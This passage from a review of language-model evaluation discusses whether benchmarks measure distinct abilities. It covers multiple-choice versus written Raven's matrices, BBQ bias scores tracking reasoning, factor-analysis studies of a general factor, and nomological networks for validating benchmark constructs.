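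Giving models the same puzzles in two formats is a more direct check. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) does this with text versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid. In one format, models chose from eight options, and in the other they wrote the missing cell themselves.

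| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 moves from last to first when the options are removed. With 200 puzzles, its gain could be chance, but the other two models' losses are too large to be chance. GPT-5 could reason before answering and the other two couldn't, which may be why it did better than they did without options. Even so, a reader who saw only one column would overestimate how firmly these puzzles rank the three models.

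### A bias test that ranks models like a reasoning test

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", and the last is correct because nothing in the text indicates who is strong. A model that assumes men are strong will pick John, but a model that reads carelessly and just picks a name might choose him too.

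An earlier factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had grouped the bias benchmark BBQ with reasoning tests, so Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its accuracy score did, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a control, they ran the same comparison on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, and it clearly correlated more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with reasoning benchmarks.

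Some of the 0.15 may reflect how little the other bias benchmarks have in common, since any test would correlate weakly with such a mixed group. But a rise in BBQ accuracy is still poor evidence that a developer has reduced bias, because better reading comprehension would also raise it. The direction of the errors is more informative, because a model that only reads poorly should pick Maria about as often as John, while a biased one should favour John. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

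Knowledge can also affect a bias score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model is given a person's age, education, race and gender and must predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. It scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. These scores correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The correlation with knowledge was negative, perhaps because models with more knowledge of real inequality predict larger gaps.

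### Factor analysis and the general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor. Factor analysis is the technique that grew out of this work. It treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, the factors, plus an error:

*xᵢ* = *Lᵢ*₁*f*₁ + *Lᵢ*₂*f*₂ + … + *eᵢ*

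Here *xᵢ* is a model's score on test *i*, each *f* is the model's standing on one factor, and each weight *L*, called a loading, measures how strongly the test score depends on that factor. The error *eᵢ* includes anything specific to the test, such as odd phrasing.

In a one-factor model with standardized scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two history quizzes with loadings of 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.64. If they correlate at 0.85, they share something the general factor doesn't explain, which is a reason to add a second factor.

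Language models show Spearman's pattern strongly. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor across ten benchmarks in 156 models. They also report that their own tests of matrices, working memory and rule-switching correlate with general capability but also measure something distinct. Only ten models took those tests, so that second claim is much less certain.

Kearns examined a far larger sample, 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. He extracted five factors, and the first accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in those scores. Kearns concluded that the factor is mostly a proxy for model size.

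His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence the factors directly, and it replaces each score *b* with a transformed score, which is, apart from constants,

log((*b* − *c*) / (1 − *b*))

where *c* is the score expected from guessing. On a two-option test, a rise from 75% to 80% adds 0.41 to the transformed score and a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.81, so gains near the top count for more. With both changes, the dominant factor disappears. The three largest factors hold 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning, and keeping track of many steps.

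However, Kearns's own results suggest that the transformation produced this result, not the size term. When he applied the transformation without the size term, the shares were almost identical at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new model also predicted scores on puzzles it hadn't seen with a lower average error than the older method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 sets of puzzles. Kearns shows convincingly that the dominant factor depends on the scale of the scores, but his case that it is an illusion created by size is weaker.

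### Economic benchmarks

Parameter counts are mostly secret for the leading commercial models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Some configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval with its professional tasks, were "economic", meaning they were meant to resemble paid work. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the ones that failed.

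Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random numbers, to decide how many factors to keep. Twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and each eigenvalue is the part of that total along one independent direction. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total, while the first eigenvalue from random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second was 0.91, below the random level, so Zhu kept one factor. Removing the trend with release date still left only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

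He then tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%, an improvement larger than chance would produce. So the scores contain some information that a single index misses, although the same data had not justified a second factor.

The two tests of validity that Zhu presents as conflicting measure different things. Parallel analysis detects a second dimension only if it is large enough to stand out from noise, but a small, real dimension can still improve predictions a little. Three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more, so the gain isn't specific to paid work. Linear methods, which fitted best, predicted better with three factors, while methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single index. Zhu always kept the other economic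 benchmarks among the predictors, so he didn't test whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything that academic tests lack.

### How many factors there are

Studies of language models have reached very different counts.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 2 | Groupings proposed in advance, then checked for fit |
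| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

The two studies used different models and tests, and also different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single test. With 44 tests and only 60 models, purely random scores would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3, so the rule can easily keep factors that are only noise. Parallel analysis is stricter in small samples and may miss a real but minor ability. The same underlying abilities could therefore produce both Zhu's one factor and Maimon and colleagues' eight.

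The size of the first factor is also unstable. Zhu gives it as 74.5% of common variance, but he calculated this after extracting three factors, because with one factor the share would be 100% whatever the data. Transforming the scores cut the first factor's share from 72% to 41% in Kearns's data, but a similar transformation raised it to 91.8% in Zhu's. Although Zhu's first factor held most of the common variance, it alone explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, far less than a plain average did. A claim such as "one factor explains three-quarters of model performance" therefore means little without the number of factors extracted and the way the scores were transformed.

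### Abilities that rise together

Even a strong general factor wouldn't prove that one mechanism produces all the scores. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Developers of language models add data, parameters and training for many skills at once, so unrelated abilities can improve together.

Suppose knowledge and reasoning scores are each the sum of a shared trend with a variance of 1 and independent variation with a variance of 0.25. The scores would correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, across all models, which is about the average correlation in Zhu's data, but they wouldn't correlate among models at the same point in the trend.

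If this were the whole explanation, adjusting for the trend should remove most of the correlation. In Kearns's data, controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's, controlling for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop, −5.3 to 32.7 points, includes zero. Both adjustments leave a lot unexplained, which is some evidence for a shared ability. But size and date are crude measures of how well a developer trained a model. Two models with the same size and date can differ in the overall quality of their training data, which would raise or lower every score together.

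Changing one model gives better evidence of whether abilities are separate than comparing many models. Turning on search greatly improves a model's answers to factual questions without teaching it to reason, and *TinyGSM* raised a small model's score on school mathematics by training it on similar problems. Researchers could go further by training a model on facts about invented people and checking whether its reasoning scores change, then training it on logic puzzles with no factual content and checking its recall. If each kind of training improved only the score for the ability it targeted, knowledge and reasoning would be separable in that model, however closely the two scores correlate across models. Kearns suggests a related approach, altering the internal circuits linked to an ability, but his data are purely observational, as are Zhu's and those of Desai and colleagues.

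### Predictions from a theory of the ability

Freiesleben proposes resolving this kind of ambiguity with Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, a network of expected relations. Judging whether a correlation of 0.6 between a knowledge test and a reasoning test is too high requires a theory of how closely the two should be related. A correlation of zero would also be a bad sign, because reasoning about medicine, for example, requires medical facts.

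A network also includes predictions that go beyond correlations between benchmarks. If a score measures recall, it should rise when developers add the relevant facts to the training data and should hardly depend on how long the model thinks. WikiProfile's results contradict the second prediction, since thinking helped models recall many facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A researcher would have to revise the theory of recall or stop calling the score a measure of it. By contrast, designers of over-refusal tests predicted that a very cautious model would do well on refusal tests and badly on theirs, and the scores of 53 models support this prediction.

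The difficulty is where to get the predictions. Freiesleben proposes borrowing them from human psychology, and Ilić and Gignac tried something close to this. They sorted benchmarks into categories from a leading theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but Kearns reports that they couldn't get an acceptable fit. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to borrow whole theories from cognitive science, because people don't have parameter counts or contaminated training data. Haznitrama and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that people and models struggled with different things. People found the matrix puzzles much easier as pictures than as text, while models did better with text. On a search game that tests working memory, people mainly had trouble remembering earlier moves, but many models made mistakes even when given a written record of every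 move.

This counts against borrowing the human categories wholesale, but not against nomological networks. Researchers can build the predictions in such a network from what they know about models, such as the effects of more data, longer reasoning or access to tools. These predictions will be less complete than those psychologists have developed over a century, but researchers can test each one by changing a model, and psychologists can seldom make comparable changes to people.

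### Which of the five proxies the data include

These studies bear on only some of the scores that evaluators use for the five constructs.

| Proxy | Presence in the datasets |
|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | Present, mostly as multiple-choice questions |
| Agreement between chains of thought | Missing, since reasoning tests are scored by accuracy |
| Completed analogies | Largely missing, apart from matrix puzzles given to ten models |
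| Preference-model scores | Missing, although some safety tests use LLM graders |
| Diversity indices | Missing |

The evidence that knowledge and reasoning scores overlap therefore doesn't extend to creativity or value alignment. Some results suggest that some of the missing scores would behave differently. Larger models produced more workable ideas but not a wider variety, and some generally strong models ranked low on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong factual answers. Diversity indices might correlate weakly or even negatively with the general factor, since training often makes a model's output less varied.

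Testing whether the scores measure separate abilities would take fairly little work. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores, so a researcher could give analogies and open-ended prompts to some of the same 53 models and add the results to the table of correlations. They would need several samples per prompt for the diversity indices, and at least two formats for each construct to avoid mistaking the effect of a shared LLM grader for a shared ability.
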